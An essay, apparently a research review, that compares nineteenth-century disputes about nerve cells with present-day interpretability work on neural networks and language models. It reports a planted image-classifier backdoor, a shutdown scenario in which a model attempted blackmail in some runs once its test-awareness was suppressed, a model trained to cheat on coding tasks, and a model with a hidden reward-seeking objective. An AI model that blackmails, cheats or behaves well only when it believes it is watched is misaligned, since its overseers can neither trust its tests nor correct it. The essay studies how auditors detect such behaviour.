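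A network's input-output behavior is the counterpart of Sherrington's reflexes. Researchers can measure it exactly on a huge number of inputs, but not on all of them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read digits in photographs and then planted a backdoor, so that it would read any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing the network's behavior on ordinary images before and after did not reveal the change. They detected it with a measure computed from the weights alone, which also traced the change to the digit 9. But the measure only works on networks with a modified design, and they doubt that anyone can build an equally good one for ordinary networks.

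### Networks with known answers

Histologists could not build a brain with known connections and count how often the black reaction showed them correctly, but researchers can run the equivalent test on neural networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms by hand for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two find duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva converted each algorithm into a network and made 100 variants of it with different weights and designs. Any method meant to tell algorithms apart by examining a network's internals can be scored on these 600 networks.

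Such tests can also measure how often two methods make the same mistake. This matters because interpretability methods share many of their inputs. A probe and a sparse autoencoder may use the same activations, and a steering experiment may use a direction that one of them found. All three may also use the same prompts. If every prompt about France also mentions Paris, all three methods could misidentify a representation of Paris as one of France.

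Suppose two methods each detect a planted mechanism in 80 of 100 networks that have it, and wrongly report it in 10 of 100 networks that don't. A report from one method has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If the methods' successes and errors are independent, both will report the mechanism in 64 percent of the networks that have it and 1 percent of those that don't, so their agreement has a ratio of 64. But if testing shows that both wrongly report it in the same 8 of the 100 networks without it, the ratio drops to 0.64 / 0.08 = 8, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a report from one method. Anatomists could only guess how much the errors of silver and methylene blue stains overlapped.

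This is the best reason to think that agreement could settle more disputes about networks than it did about nerve cells. But the error rates apply only to networks like the ones tested. Hand-written networks are unusually tidy, and the audits of habits planted in language models have a similar limitation.

### Several explanations of one network

Even error-free methods might not lead to a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards for a good explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can uniquely determine its parameters.

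They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. An explanation had to give an algorithm made of simple logical steps and say where in the network each step happens. Even this task can be done by different algorithms. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

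Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute exclusive-or when the rest is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly, and could interpret each as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. Neurons matched a step only if changing them had the same effect on the output as changing the step. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, fitting the network in a total of 159 ways.

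When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one interpretation, and preferring the simplest did not reduce the number to one.

The counts make the conflict look somewhat larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with spare neurons might carry out the same step in two places. The number of explanations also fell when they trained a network on up to four logical functions at once, perhaps because this left fewer spare neurons. The conflict is harder to dismiss when two different algorithms both pass a causal test perfectly.

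It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which are far too large for such a search. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Those layers were again only one to three neurons wide, so this is modest evidence about what happens at larger scales.

Whether several explanations are a problem depends on whether they predict different results. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for every input and every intervention, researchers cannot choose between them with any combination of methods, and someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use either. If the predictions differ for some intervention, a researcher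 can try it. This was possible in the dispute over nerve cells, because the two sides predicted different results.

So the result is a strong argument against accepting an explanation just because it passes one test. It is a weaker argument against using several methods, because Méloux and colleagues applied their tests separately and did not count how many explanations would pass all of them.

### When two explanations are the same

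Researchers also need a way to tell whether two methods have given the same explanation in different words. Sun and Toneva call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this without writing out either explanation, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, then check whether that network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the activations don't distinguish the two networks, and near 0 if they always do.

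Pairs of hand-written networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

Sun and Toneva then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits to predict "Mary". The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it, because Sun and Toneva used the earlier researchers' circuits to decide which parts of the models they could safely alter.

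Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead consider two networks equivalent if their outputs match for every possible input, apart from a constant factor. A sorting network and a counting network that always gave matching outputs would be the same by this definition but different by Sun and Toneva's. The right definition depends on the question. Someone worried about a backdoor cares about the output for every input, while someone who wants to know how a network recognizes a complete list cares about the steps. So two researchers could accept all the same results and still disagree about whether their explanations match, much as anatomists who accepted "the neuron doctrine" did not all accept the same claims.

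### Principles for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose six principles, numbered 0 to 5, for getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They drew the principles from neuroscience done after the dispute over nerve cells, but each has a parallel in that dispute.

| Principle | Parallel from the dispute over nerve cells |
|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on how the researcher measured | Silver rarely entered sheathed axons, so they seemed to end where the sheath began |
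| 1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis | Apáthy's stain showed neurofibrils, and he took them to be the conducting unit |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information the system uses | Neurofibrils run through nerve cells but do not carry the impulses |
| 3. Separate whether a part matters from what it does | Curare showed that the junction between nerve and muscle mattered, but not how it worked |
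| 4. Separate what the parts do from how they depend on one another | Sherrington had to find out that bending a leg also inhibits the muscles that straighten it |
| 5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and revise the unit if necessary | Young climbing fibers moved from the Purkinje cell's body to its dendrites, but stayed with the same kind of cell |

Hu and colleagues intend for researchers to revisit earlier principles when results under later ones give them reason to. For example, the individual parts of a language model that carry out a task may change during training while the overall algorithm stays much the same, which suggests that the algorithm is a better unit of explanation than the parts.

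Their example for the fourth principle is an experiment on mice preparing to move, when an area on each side of the brain is active. When experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The contrast showed that each side can restore the other. By repeating one method and changing only whether they silenced one side or both, the experimenters learned more than they would have from a second method that merely agreed with the first.

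The six principles are useful for identifying what a result leaves open. They are less useful for deciding how much weight to give several results that agree, because a researcher could follow all six using a single tool whose flaw affects every step.

### The global workspace claim

Independent evidence can be hard to count, as a recent claim about language models shows. According to global workspace theory, most processes in the human brain run separately and outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 6, 2026) contrasts the brain's unconscious adjustments to posture with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

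Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that language models have something similar. They argue that a model can report, control and reason with a small set of its representations, while most of its processing goes on without them. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

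Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

where h_layer is the activations at that layer and h_final is the activations at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second, and they average it over a thousand passages. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then converting the result to words as the model's own output stage would, gives a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to say. Each word has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

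| Line of evidence | Main result | Where the J-lens comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" in the activations changes the sport the model names | Supplies the directions to swap |
| Control | "Orange" tops the list when the model copies an unrelated sentence after an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits | Makes the reading |
| Reasoning | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes an answer about legs from 8 to 6; 70 percent of such swaps worked | Supplies the directions |
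| Reasoning, using probes | The part of a probe inside the J-space changed 61 percent of answers, and the rest of it 28 percent | Divides probes made without it |
| Many uses | Swapping "France" for "China" changes the capital, language and continent; 76 of 192 such swaps worked | Supplies the directions |
| Selectivity | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the language the model names, but it still continues the passage in Spanish | Supplies the directions |
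| Ablation | Removing the ten strongest directions can nearly abolish multi-step reasoning but spares simple classification | Chooses what to remove |
| Layers and capacity | Readings make sense from about a third of the way through the model, with about 25 directions active at once | Makes the measurement |
| Wiring | The next layer amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones | Chooses the directions |
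| Training | When a user mentions an overdose, "dangerous" appears early in the finished model but not in an earlier version | Makes the reading |
| Ambiguous input | Activations switch sharply between two countries from 38 percent of the way through | Not used in the main measurement |
| Reflection training | Practice at voicing ethical principles reduced dishonesty in other situations | Not used to measure behavior, only to look for the cause |

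Ten of the twelve lines depend on the J-lens. Even the probes and some sparse autoencoder features depend on it, because Gurnee and colleagues made them without the lens but then used it to decide which of them belonged to the J-space. If the lens puts the boundary of the J-space in the wrong place, the same error affects the probes and features.

The ten lines of evidence are still more than one result repeated ten times. A skeptic could say that the lens picks out directions with strong effects on the output, so changing them will of course change the model's answers. This is largely true of the report experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues expected some relationship of this kind from the way they built the lens. But the skeptic's explanation does not predict that a swap would change the language the model names without changing the language it writes in. Size alone does not explain the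 results either. When the researchers made equally large changes inside and outside the J-space, the new answer was among the model's top five in 59 percent of trials for changes inside and 5 percent for changes outside.

The lens may also miss ideas that have no single word, because it has one direction for each item in the model's vocabulary. In some layers, the autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space were amplified even more than the lens's own directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the workspace. They also warn that the workspace may seem to begin a third of the way through the model only because the lens fails in earlier layers.

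The experiment with ambiguous input helps check that last point. Researchers replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a numerical mixture of two countries, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers, the activations shifted gradually as the mixture changed. From 38 percent of the way through the layers, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is about where the workspace starts according to the lens.

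The result deserves extra weight because outside experts had asked for something like it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, had objected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the evidence did not show "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none way information enters the human workspace. The analysis of ambiguous input came after their first draft. But a network without a workspace might also settle on one reading of an ambiguous word at some depth, so the experiment is good evidence that something changes at that layer and much weaker evidence that a shared workspace begins there.

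The other line of evidence that does not rely on the lens came from testing a prediction. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to answer interruptions with ethical reflections. In tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Practice at writing about honesty might make a model more honest with or without a workspace, so the improvement alone is weak evidence for one. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, which is stronger evidence, but that step required the lens.

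The commentary also includes work by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, but a replication that uses the same lens cannot expose a flaw in that lens.

There is strong evidence that the J-space has a special role in what a model reports and in some of its reasoning, but weaker evidence that it forms a single workspace. A good test would be to look for the workspace without using output words, for instance by searching for the directions that the largest number of later parts of the network read from, and then check whether those directions match the J-space. Researchers could also build some networks with a shared workspace and some without, and see whether the lens distinguishes the two kinds.

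### Why claims about goals are harder

The claim that a model represents a spider makes a specific prediction about what happens when someone swaps that representation for one of an ant. A claim about a model's goal covers what the model would do in many situations, including ones nobody has tried. For example, a model that aims to be honest and one that aims to look honest during tests may behave identically in every test.

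Unlike Sherrington's dogs, a language model may also recognize that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which an assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71 percent of them it said that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake" and "fictional", the model said so in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13. Removing so many directions may have disturbed other reasoning too, and the model still refused in most runs. Even so, the absence of blackmail in the original runs was poor evidence of what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

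Looking inside the model avoids some of this problem but creates another, because finding a word in the activations doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal. The J-lens lists words without showing how they relate. "Blackmail" might appear because a model is planning it, because it predicts that someone else will do it, or because it has rejected it as an option.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments shows the danger. They applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, and found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" even when the request was ordinary. But many of these words already appeared at an earlier checkpoint, after the model was trained on invented documents about cheating and before it was trained to cheat. The lens had correctly detected a change in the model, but at that stage the words were better evidence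 of the documents it had been trained on than of what it was trying to do.

They also examined the model from the hidden-objective audit and found "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words even when the question was simple arithmetic. Neither word ever appeared in the list for a comparison model without the objective. The difference is clear, but they knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not know the objective would have had to notice two words among many ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant", and then work out whether the model was seeking reward, avoiding bias or merely representing facts about its training.

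To support a claim about a model's goal, a researcher would need to predict what the model will do in a new situation where rival goals lead to different choices. The researcher would then need to change the supposed representation of the goal and see whether the choice changes as predicted. The model would also have to treat the situation as real, or the researcher would learn only how it behaves in tests.
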